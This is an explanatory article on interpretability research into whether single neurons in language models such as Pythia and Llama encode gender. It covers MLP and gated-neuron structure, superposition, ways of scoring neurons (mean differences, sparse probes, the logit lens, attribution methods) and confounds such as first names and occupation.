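# Gender neurons in language models: how a single neuron is tied to a concept, and what that shows

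## What would it mean for one neuron to encode gender?

A gender neuron is a single number inside a language model that rises when the text concerns a woman and stays low when it concerns a man, or the reverse. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, have reported such neurons in several models. Some want to locate a model's social biases and remove them. Others use gender as a convenient test of the more general idea that single parts of a network can represent single concepts.

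In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that encode gender. They took names of people from Wikidata, an open database that lists each person's sex or gender, and searched a large text collection for those names. They cut each passage off at the name and ran 6,000 passages through Pythia, a family of open language models. They examined the neurons' values only on the surname, since a first name like "Mary" is already a strong clue to gender. In the largest model they studied, with 6.9 billion parameters, they found individual neurons whose values separated women from men. Such a neuron would be active on "Curie" after "Marie" and inactive on "Curie" after "Pierre", so it can't be responding to the surname alone.

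Saying that this neuron "encodes" gender can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and the surname experiment supports only the weakest. To tell these claims apart, we need to know something about where a neuron sits in the network and what its value does there.

### Inside the MLP layer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream (4,096 numbers in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the residual stream as the main communication channel of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The vector starts with fixed values for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this Pythia model. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves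 information between token positions, so the vector at "Curie" can include information from "Marie". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts take the residual stream as input and add their results back to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to predict the next token.

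In its plain form the MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one token after a rescaling step, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple curve that the network applies to each number separately. The classic choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pythia uses GELU, a smoothed version of it. The neurons are the numbers that come out of $\sigma$, and the value of a neuron on a given token is its activation. Gurnee and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for exactly these numbers, though other authors apply it to any element of any internal vector. By their count the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has 524,288 neurons, which comes to 16,384 per layer.

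For a single neuron $i$ the equation reduces to

$$a_i = \sigma(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x + b_i)$$

and the neuron then adds $a_i\,w_{\text{out},i}$ to the residual stream. The input weights $w_{\text{in},i}$ fix what the neuron detects, or "reads": their product with $x$ is large when the stream points in roughly the same direction as they do. The output weights $w_{\text{out},i}$ fix what it adds, or "writes". A gender neuron in the full sense would detect whatever earlier layers have recorded about a woman, and would add something that makes "she" more likely than "he" further on.

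Many recent models use a gated MLP instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several such designs with the plain one at equal size and cost, found that the best of them predicted text slightly better, and credited the improvement to "divine benevolence" for want of an explanation. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights. In the common SwiGLU version, leaving out the bias terms,

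$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish behaves much like ReLU, so the first factor roughly determines whether the neuron is on, and the second determines how strongly it activates and with which sign.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron's activation can be large and negative as well as large and positive, so the neuron can subtract its output weights from the stream as well as add them. One neuron could therefore push towards "she" on some texts and towards "he" on others. They also note that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. This means a positive activation has no special status in a gated model, and "active" ought to mean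 far from zero in either direction.

A strong activation also doesn't show what the neuron does with what it detects. Across twelve gated models, Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to add more of the direction they read, while those in later layers tend to remove it. So a neuron that is active on women might be strengthening the signal for "woman" or removing it.

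In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) show both signs in Llama-7B. After "The nurse is a", the model ranks "woman" 15th and "man" 109th among its candidates for the next token. After "The guard is a", it ranks "man" 4th and "woman" 189th. To find which tokens a neuron makes more or less likely, they multiplied its output weights by the unembedding matrix.

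| Neuron | Positive activation raises | Positive activation lowers | Activation, "nurse" | Activation, "guard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, no. 17 | herself, woman, actress | himself, male, gentlemen | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Layer 14, no. 6938 | himself, male, his | herself, woman, lady | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Layer 20, no. 3114 | herself, mother, daughter | himself, son, father | 1.09 | −0.03 |

The layer 14 neuron's output weights favour male words, but its value on the nurse sentence is slightly negative, so it makes those words less likely there. All three neurons shift the prediction towards "woman" in one sentence and towards "man" in the other. The result is neat, but it rests on two sentences, and Yu and Ananiadou picked the neurons because they ranked highly in both. They also describe the neurons with the plain equation, although Llama's MLP is gated, so their account of the neurons'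 inputs leaves out one of the two sets of input weights.

### Why look at neurons at all

Any one of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream is a less promising place to look for gender than a neuron, for a reason given in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). If you multiply a word embedding, the learned vector for a word, by a random invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next weights, every number in the embedding changes but the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect any one of those numbers to encode gender. The paper treats the residual stream the same way, because the layers read from it and write to it through matrices.

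This trick fails for MLP neurons because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. If two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the inputs become 1.41 and 0, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The results differ, so the choice of axes matters. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Asking what a neuron means requires at least a privileged basis. Having one makes training somewhat more likely to line concepts up with neurons, but they stress that it doesn't guarantee this.

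According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the residual stream has no preferred axes before training but acquires some during it. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues measured how strong this preference is in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026). They ran the same 627 sentences through pairs of models, matched each residual-stream dimension of one model with the most similar dimension of the other, and then repeated the matching after rotating the axes at random. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. This drop is small but real, since it appeared in all twelve pairs. The best rotation they could find did far better than the original axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the preferred axes are in the MLP and attention branches and that the residual stream has none.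 The two papers therefore disagree, but only about a small effect, and the MLP is still the best place to start looking for a single number that encodes gender.

### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this person is a woman", but the field has no agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property that most humans would recognise. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining it as a property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. The problem is worse here, because gender would then be a feature only if some network has a gender neuron.

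A variable is a quantity with several possible values that later computation can use. Gender as a variable might take the values male, female and neither. A neuron can encode a feature, such as "woman", without encoding the whole variable. Suppose a ReLU neuron outputs 3 for women and 0 for men, "table" and "Tuesday". Later layers can't use its output to distinguish men from things with no gender. To encode the whole variable, one neuron would need three distinct levels (a gated neuron could use positive, negative and zero). Otherwise the model needs a second neuron for men.

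A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or of residual-stream dimensions, along which a feature varies. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is a gender direction. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. A model could have a direction that tracks gender very well but is spread evenly over 200 neurons, none of which is a gender neuron.

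A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, such as women, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones, such as women's surnames and Python code. The boundary between features is partly a matter of judgment. A neuron that is active on "queen", "sister" and "actress" hardly counts as polysemantic, because the words share a meaning. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron faceted, and concede that there is no formal test for shared meaning.

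Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, and a network can use those. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If the directions for "woman" and "royalty" had a cosine of 0.1, a passage with "royalty" at strength 5 would register 0.5 on the scale for "woman", even if the passage was about a king. Superposition across neurons forces at least some of them to be polysemantic, but a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. A neuron active on both women and Python code may just mean that the features lie along axes rotated relative to the neurons. To show superposition, a researcher has to compare the number of features with the number of neurons in the layer.

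### Four things called gender

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) separate two kinds of gender that earlier work on language models often mixed. Factual gender comes from the meaning of a word or from the person named, as when a model continues "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she". Stereotypical gender is a guess from an association, as when the model continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she". The model outputs the same token in both cases, but the first completion comes from knowing English and the second from a bias. They follow the field's custom of treating names as factual, and acknowledge that this can be inaccurate.

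The Pythia neurons relate to factual information about gender, since their labels come from Wikidata. The Llama neurons responded to "nurse" and "guard", jobs stereotypically associated with women and men. Both studies report gender neurons, but it remains unclear whether they found the same kind of thing.

Grammatical gender is a separate concept. It is the noun class that governs agreement in languages such as French. The French word for a sentry, *la sentinelle*, stays feminine even when the sentry is a man. English has no grammatical gender, so experiments on English text avoid this source of confusion.

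A neuron could also respond to gender as a topic, and so be active on passages about equal pay or women's football regardless of whom a given sentence describes. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case with sport. Some neurons were active on the names of particular kinds of athlete, but most of these neurons also responded to nearly any word connected with the athlete's sport.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) points out that most studies also treat gender as binary. With only two labels, no experiment can distinguish a neuron for "woman" from a neuron for "not a man". The paper adds a neutral category, which covers singular "they" and job titles without a gender, and its larger dataset has 8,600 sentences for each of the three categories. Veloso and Schütze likewise record how often a model prefers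 a third answer such as "they" or "person". In these datasets, "neutral" describes the wording. Singular "they" can refer to a non-binary person or to someone whose gender the text doesn't give, so a neuron that tracks the neutral category might be tracking either.

### A ladder of claims

Someone who says that one neuron encodes gender may be claiming any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest.

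1. The neuron's activation correlates with gender in some set of texts.
2. It does so in all contexts: on surnames, but also on pronouns, kinship words and job titles.
3. The neuron responds to nothing else.
4. Later layers use the neuron, so that changing its activation changes the model's output.
5. Nothing else in the model carries the information.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because the later claims don't follow from the earlier ones. A neuron might respond only to women without any later layer using it. Later layers might also rely for gender on a neuron that is active on Python code too, in which case the fourth claim would be true but the third would be false.

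These claims require different evidence, as the surname neurons in Pythia show. Labelled passages and a sparse probe, a simple classifier restricted to one or a few neurons, are enough for the first claim. The second would require labelled text of other kinds, since the probe's data covered only surnames. Gurnee and colleagues call the third "extremely difficult" to prove, even for their best candidate for a monosemantic neuron, which is active on French text. Someone would have to search billions of tokens for rare exceptions, and a few are already known, because the neuron is also active on French names in texts that aren't French.

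To test the fourth claim, researchers have to intervene in the model. Gurnee and colleagues disabled single neurons for facts about people, including gender, while the model classified people, and found a very limited effect. They suggest that the model may have computed the person's gender earlier, so that the neuron only reflects an existing result. Or other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for the loss, in which case the fourth claim could still be true of the neuron while the fifth is false. Disabling one neuron at a time can't distinguish between these two explanations.

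## How is a neuron that tracks gender found?

Most studies look for gender neurons in much the same way. Researchers collect text labeled by gender, run it through the model and record every neuron's activation. They score each neuron, keep those that pass a threshold, and check them on text they didn't use to choose them. The studies differ mainly in how they calculate the score. Some scores compare a neuron's activations with the gender labels, which is enough to support the weakest claim, that the two correlate. Others estimate how much the neuron changes the model's prediction, so they provide evidence about whether later layers use it.

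### The labelled text

The neurons a search finds depend on which examples it compares. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with politicians. If the search compares politicians' names with random words, a neuron that is active on any person's name will look like a politician neuron. If the data contain only names, a neuron that responds to everything political will look like one too. A search for gender needs to compare women's names with men's names, because a neuron that responds to people in general would separate women's names from words like "table" and "Tuesday" almost perfectly.

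In the gender dataset that Gurnee and colleagues built, half of the 6,000 passages end in a woman's name and half in a man's. The passages are at most 128 tokens long and come from the test portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. Where several people in Wikidata share a name, the researchers used the entry with the most information. They dropped names that occurred only once and allowed no name more than three times, so that a neuron responding to one famous person couldn't score well. They built similar datasets for other facts about people, such as occupation and whether the person is alive, and ran all of the datasets through seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

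The researcher also has to decide at which tokens to measure a neuron's activation. Gurnee and colleagues measured it only at the surname, which excludes neurons that respond only to the token of a first name such as "Mary". But attention can still carry information from the first name, or from an earlier "she", to the surname's position. Both a neuron that tracks the person's gender and a narrower one that is active on any word after "Mary" rely on this information, so measuring at the surname doesn't rule out the narrower one.

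You et al. instead pooled all the tokens of each sentence, and every sentence in their larger dataset contains a gendered term and a matching pronoun. Most of the neurons they selected are in the first three layers, where we would expect neurons that detect single words such as "she". The two searches may well have found different kinds of neurons.

### Comparing activations with labels

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's mean activation on women and its mean activation on men:

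$$\Delta = \mu_w - \mu_m$$

Take an invented neuron and the surnames of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Its mean activation is 1.8 on the women and 0.2 on the men, with standard deviations (the typical spread around the mean) of 0.6 and 0.5. The mean difference is 1.6. That would be a lot for this neuron, but very little for one whose activations vary by hundreds from token to token. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the spread:

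$$d = \frac{\mu_w-\mu_m}{\sqrt{(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_m^2)/2}} = \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{(0.36+0.25)/2}} \approx 2.9$$

Psychologists commonly call a d of 0.8 large, so the two groups barely overlap here.

Another score ignores the size of the activation and counts how often the neuron fires. If it fires on a share $p_w$ of the women and $p_m$ of the men, the log-odds difference is

$$\Lambda = \log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}$$

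You et al. count any activation above zero as firing. If the invented activations followed bell curves, the neuron would fire for 999 of the women and 655 of the men, a log-odds difference of about 6.3. (Real activations are distributed differently. GELU outputs, for example, never go below about −0.17.) If the neuron fired for one fewer woman, the difference would drop to 5.6, because log-odds change very fast when a share is close to 0 or 1.

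Their third measure divides the mean difference by the size of the contrast group's mean. The invented neuron scores 8, but it would score 89 if the men's mean were 0.02 instead of 0.2. Each measure can be misleading in a different way, which is a reason to combine them. You and colleagues normalise all three and merge them into one score. They compute this score for feminine, masculine and neutral text, comparing each with the other two pooled. A neuron counts as feminine only if its feminine score is the highest of the three and passes the thresholds.

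However, both models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, have gated MLPs, whose neurons can carry information in large negative values. A neuron that takes large negative values on text about women and stays near zero otherwise would get a low feminine score, and the method might even label it masculine.

The 1-sparse probe turns the search into a classification test. It is a logistic regression that receives a single neuron's activation $a$ and estimates the probability that the person is a woman:

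$$P(\text{woman}\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta a+\beta_0)}}$$

Training chooses the two numbers $\beta$ and $\beta_0$. Since the probability rises or falls steadily with $a$, the probe amounts to a cut-off: it answers "woman" on one side of some value and "man" on the other. With a cut-off of 1.0, the invented neuron gives these results:

| | Above 1.0 ("woman") | 1.0 or below ("man") |
|---|---|---|
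| 1,000 women | 909 | 91 |
| 1,000 men | 55 | 945 |

Precision is the share of "woman" answers that are right, and recall is the share of women that the probe finds. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{909}{909+55}\approx 0.94 \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{909}{1000}\approx 0.91$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx 0.93$$

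Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a cut-off of 1.4, the probe would misclassify only 8 men as women, but it would miss 252 women, and F1 would fall to 0.85.

Comparing precision and recall can also suggest what the neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues read high recall with low precision as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic or responds to something broader than the label, and high precision with low recall as a sign that it responds to something narrower. For example, if a neuron is nearly always right when it classifies someone as a woman but misses most women, we might check whether it responds only to actresses.

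A probe with several neurons is harder to interpret. If one neuron classifies badly but three together classify well, the model may be storing the feature in superposition, or the feature may be a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer, whom a model could represent with one neuron for "alive", one for "female" and one for "plays football".

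A good score still has to hold up on new text, because the researcher has picked the best of a very large number of neurons. If all 524,288 neurons in the largest Pythia model carried only bell-shaped noise, the highest-scoring one would reach a d of about 0.2 with 1,000 surnames of each gender. With ten of each, it would reach almost 3, as high as the invented neuron above. On new names its score would fall towards zero, while a real gender neuron would keep most of its score. The new names should belong to different people, otherwise a neuron that responds to just a few individuals might pass the test.

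### What the Pythia search found

Testing every neuron thoroughly would have taken too long, so for each model, layer and feature, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference (one in sixteen of a layer's neurons in the largest model). They then compared several ways of choosing among these, training a new probe on each set of chosen neurons and measuring its F1 on held-out examples. The table averages the results over all models and more than 100 features, using the best layer in each case.

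| How the neurons were chosen | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weight in a larger probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best subset | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

Mutual information measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the label, and it can detect relationships that a difference in means would miss. For single neurons, it took a hundred times as long as subtracting the means and gave no better results, so subtraction is good enough for finding candidates.

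The averages of 0.83 and 0.57 cover parts of speech, programming languages and much else, so they aren't results for gender. They would also be hard to apply to gender, because the F1 a probe gets by always giving the same answer depends on how common the feature is. If half the examples are women, a probe that always answers "woman" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. That is higher than the average for a random neuron, so an F1 for gender means little until it is compared with 0.67. In the data on programming languages, where only one example in nine has the feature, a probe that always says the feature is present has an F1 of 0.2.

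The random neurons may also have had an advantage. Gurnee and colleagues write that they filtered neurons before training probes in all their experiments. If they also filtered before picking neurons at random, the random neurons had already shown some link with the feature.

The evidence on gender itself is a set of plots showing the best gender neuron in each layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Across the seven models, facts about people, taken together, were easier to read from a few neurons in larger models, while size made little difference for parts of speech. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that smaller models have no dedicated neurons for such facts. A search in a small model could therefore find no gender neuron even if larger models in the same family have one.

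### Listing the words a neuron promotes

All the scores so far concern a neuron's input side, that is, when it is active. The logit lens concerns its output weights and needs no text at all. Researchers multiply them by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one number for every token in the vocabulary:

$$v_i = W_U\,w_{\text{out},i}$$

The neuron would change token $t$'s logit, the model's score for that token, by $a_i\,v_{i,t}$ if the neuron did not affect later layers and there were no final rescaling. Sorting the list puts the words that the neuron promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom. Yu and Ananiadou used this method to produce their word lists for the Llama neurons.

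Suppose the entry for "she" in the invented neuron's list is 0.1 higher than the entry for "he". At its average activation on women, 1.8, the neuron adds 0.18 to the difference between the two logits, which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by $e^{0.18}$, or about 1.2. At its average activation on men, 0.2, the factor is about 1.02. So a neuron can separate women from men very well and still have only a small effect on which pronoun the model predicts.

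The list can also show that a neuron does more than it first appears to. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons that are active on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the probability of most capitalised words and lower that of most lower-case words. However, they raise the probability of a few lower-case words, including "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they also help the model write web addresses.

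The logit lens works best near the end of the network. An early neuron might add a signal for "woman" that later layers turn into "she", so its list might contain no pronouns. In a gated model, the list also reverses when the activation is negative. A list full of female words doesn't show that the neuron ever activates on text about women, so the logit lens can only supplement the surname test.

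### Estimating the effect on the prediction

Gurnee and colleagues' neurons for facts about people had very little effect when they disabled them one at a time, and no score based on activations and labels could have predicted that. The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to set its activation $\bar a$ to zero and see how far the probability $P$ of some output, such as "she", falls:

$$\text{effect}=P(\bar a)-P(0)$$

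This takes a separate run of the model for each neuron and each prompt, or more than half a million runs per prompt in the largest Pythia model. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a cheaper estimate. If we assume that the probability changes along a straight line as the activation falls to zero, the effect is the activation times the slope:

$$P(\bar a)-P(0)\approx \bar a\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=\bar a}$$

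The slope, or gradient, comes from backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons.

For gender, a pair of sentences is better than one. Take "The queen said that" and "The king said that", and let $m$ be the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences by the gradient of $m$:

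$$s = \big(a_{\text{queen}}-a_{\text{king}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the formula with singular and plural subjects. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between "key" and "keys" and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference. For gender, a neuron that separates kings from queens but doesn't affect the pronoun scores near zero, as does one that promotes "she" equally after both.

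The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Suppose, in another invented example, that the probability of "she" depends on the neuron's activation as $P(a)=1/(1+e^{-4a})$ and that the activation is 1.8. The probability is then 0.999, and setting the neuron to zero would lower it to 0.5, an effect of about 0.5. Activation times gradient gives only 0.005, about a hundredth of the true effect, because the curve is almost flat near 1.8.

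Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from zero to the actual activation. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, give the formula and the sum that approximates it in practice:

$$\mathrm{IG}=\bar a\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar a)}{\partial a}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{\bar a}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar a\right)}{\partial a}$$

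Here $m$ is the number of steps. With ten steps, the invented neuron gets 0.41, which is still too low but far closer to 0.5.

If only this neuron changes along the path, the exact integral is $P(\bar a)-P(0)$, the effect of switching the neuron off. For a single neuron, it is therefore better to switch it off directly, which takes one extra run. Integrated gradients save time only when the researcher scales many neurons together, because each backward pass then gives the gradients for all of them. These scores divide a joint effect among the neurons, so a neuron's score may differ from the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

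The result also depends on where the path starts. A path from zero counts everything the neuron contributes to "she", including what it would contribute after "king". A path from its activation on the king sentence to its activation on the queen sentence counts only the change in that contribution between the two sentences, which is closer to what we mean by gender.

According to *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), integrated gradients began in 2017 as a way to score a network's inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to internal neurons in 2019, and Dai and colleagues used it in 2022 to look for neurons that store facts in transformers. Researchers later applied it to social bias, languages and cultures.

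### Attribution methods since 2025

Recent work has changed which effect researchers measure, how they compute the gradient, and whether they score neurons one at a time. Most of the tests used verb agreement, arithmetic or factual questions. Verb agreement is the closest to gender, because in both cases the model has to choose between two forms based on an earlier word.

A neuron can get a high attribution score because it helps with nearly every answer. Chen and colleagues turned factual questions into multiple-choice questions and found that some of the top neurons in Llama-2-7B just promoted option letters or words like "the". They therefore lowered a neuron's score if it ranked highly on many questions, and removed the most common neurons. To check the result, they suppressed the selected neurons, about 13 per question, and compared the change in the probability of the right answer on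 related and unrelated questions. For school subjects, the change was 5.6 times as large on related questions as on unrelated ones. Without the lowered scores the ratio was 1.1, and for neurons chosen by high activation alone it was 1.0, which means no specific effect. A search for gender neurons could similarly pick out a neuron that promotes all pronouns. Such a neuron could rank highly on any sentence that calls for "she", unless the researcher measures "she" against "he".

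A score based on pronouns may also miss neurons that matter for gender in other ways. *NEAT* (2025) argues that earlier methods fail to represent a concept as a whole, and uses concept vectors to locate the neurons responsible for it. For gender, this would mean looking for neurons tied to "woman" in general, whether or not the next word is a pronoun. *NEAT* also reports needing less computation than the best previous method.

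Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. During the backward pass, RelP treats the model's nonlinear parts, such as attention weights and the curve in each neuron, as constants fixed at their values for the current input. This makes the gradient less erratic and requires one backward pass instead of the ten they had used before. They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on sentence pairs such as "The parent" and "The parents", kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons, still far more than one, were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly. Selecting neurons also gave sets about 100 times smaller than selecting dimensions of the MLP's output, as expected if neurons form a privileged basis.

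Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used no labels. To score each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own top prediction and took the absolute value. They then looked for groups of neurons that ranked highly together across ten million prompts. A researcher interested in gender would then search these groups for one that selects pronouns. In a check of the score, the top 40 neurons in one layer included 17 of the 28 neurons that another team had already tied to addition, and 14 of the 15 it had tied to weekdays.

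Shilov and colleagues also compared eight scores in a smaller run with one million prompts. A group of neurons "explained" a prompt if removing the group disrupted the prediction, and keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction. Groups found with activation times gradient explained 9.9% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the gradient alone, 2.5% to 2.7% for three scores based on activation alone, and 2.9% for randomly shuffled groups. The activation scores did no better than random shuffling, which counts against looking for important neurons simply by how active they are. The result doesn't settle how well the mean difference or Cohen's d works, because those compare activations between two kinds of text and the activation scores here did not.

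All these methods score each neuron separately, but neurons can depend on one another. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "she", switching off just one changes nothing, so even a perfect measure of single effects would score both at zero. Testing every combination of $n$ neurons would take $2^n$ runs. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking instead. All components of the model start with equal scores. At each training step, the method draws a random number $k$, leaves roughly the top $k$ components as they are, and moves the others towards their values on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ varies, the same ranking has to work for both small and large groups of components.

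The method ranked first on the public leaderboard of a benchmark for locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour, with 5.6 points against 1.95 for the runner-up. That result was for connections between larger components, but the paper also tests single neurons. The first training step reproduces a version of the older score, activation times gradient, and further training improves on it. In a search for gender neurons, the ranking would show which neurons to keep first for the model to keep writing "she" after "queen". A neuron could carry the same information and still rank low if the neurons above it are already enough.

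## What can make a neuron look like a gender neuron when it is not one?

A search for the best match among half a million neurons will always return one, even if none of them represents gender. The neuron may have matched the labels by luck, or it may respond to something else that correlates with gender in the chosen texts. Larger samples make a lucky match less likely, but ruling out a correlation requires texts in which the other feature and gender don't go together.

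### Luck

Take pure noise again, in all 524,288 neurons of the largest Pythia model, and assume that the neurons are independent of one another. On $n$ passages, the correlation between one such neuron and the gender labels would typically be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ away from zero. If these correlations follow a bell curve, the largest of them, counting both signs, would be about 4.9 times as big:

$$|r|_{\max}\approx\frac{4.9}{\sqrt{n}}$$

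With 50 passages this gives 0.69, or about 0.6 after correcting for the limit of 1 on correlations. Many researchers would treat a correlation of 0.6 as a discovery. With the 6,000 passages that Gurnee and colleagues used, the best noise neuron would reach only about 0.06. The invented neuron from the surname example has a correlation of 0.82, well above both figures. The calculation is approximate because real neurons partly duplicate one another and their activations don't follow bell curves.

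Researchers can also correct for the number of neurons they search. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) looked for neurons that distinguish original prose from AI-written prose. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 0.001 by 98,304 neurons gave a threshold of about one in a hundred million. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett, Miller and Wolford scanned a dead Atlantic salmon to argue for such corrections.

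A neuron can pass such a threshold even if it is only weakly related to the labels. With 6,000 passages, a correlation of about 0.075 would pass, though it accounts for only half a percent of the variation in the labels.

### Confounds

A confound is anything besides gender that differs between the texts about women and the texts about men. If 400 of 1,000 women in a dataset are actors but only 100 of 1,000 men are, a neuron that fires only on actors would have a correlation of 0.35 with gender. That is more than five times what chance could produce with 6,000 passages, and collecting more passages would only make the false result look more certain.

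A neuron that is active on a surname may be responding to an earlier "she" or "her" rather than to the person's gender. To check, we can drop all passages that contain a pronoun and see whether the neuron still separates women from men. We can also try sentences that use "she" for something other than a woman, or that mention a woman without using a pronoun. A neuron that detects the word would fire on "she" when it refers to a ship, but not on "my sister".

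**First names.** A neuron that responds to names like Marie can also look like a gender neuron. To rule this out, we need texts that show gender in some other way, such as "Mrs Curie" or "his sister, Dr Curie". Names that both women and men use also help, because "my aunt Jordan" and "my uncle Jordan" differ in gender but share the name. We can also test the neuron on phrases like "St Mary's Hospital", which contains a woman's name but refers to a building.

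A neuron that responds to occupation can look like a gender neuron. The neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found respond differently to "nurse" and "guard", but so would a neuron for medicine, which would be active on "nurse" and inactive on "guard". The neurons they found also promote female and male words, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. A control would compare the neurons' activity on female and male nurses and female and male guards. A neuron for medicine would respond differently to the two jobs but not to women and men in the same job.

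A neuron that responds to nationality, age or period can be mistaken for a gender neuron in the same way. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular kinds of athlete, their hockey neuron turned out to be more like a Canada neuron.

If labels for other properties exist, we can score the same neuron on all of them. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models trained on tables of data, does this formally by measuring how unusual the neuron's link with each concept is compared with other neurons' links, then calculating what share of the total across concepts falls on one concept. For a neuron unrelated to any of ten concepts, the chance that gender would take at least half the total is $0.5^9$, or about 0.2%. This calculation assumes that the concepts are independent, but gender and occupation are related in most collections of text.

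**Gender as a topic.** A neuron that is active whenever gender comes up can easily be mistaken for one that tracks a particular gender. Neuronpedia, a public directory of what researchers have found inside language models, has an entry with a similar ambiguity, for a feature in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B. The feature is a direction in the residual stream rather than an MLP neuron. It was learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the residual stream into many directions that are each rarely active. One automatic label, generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash, is "male". Another, generated by o4-mini, describes the feature as active on the words "male" or "female". The first label refers to one gender and the second to gender as a topic. The entry has no example texts to show which is right, and the tokens that the feature promotes most, which include "-girl" and "buckets", don't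 show it either.

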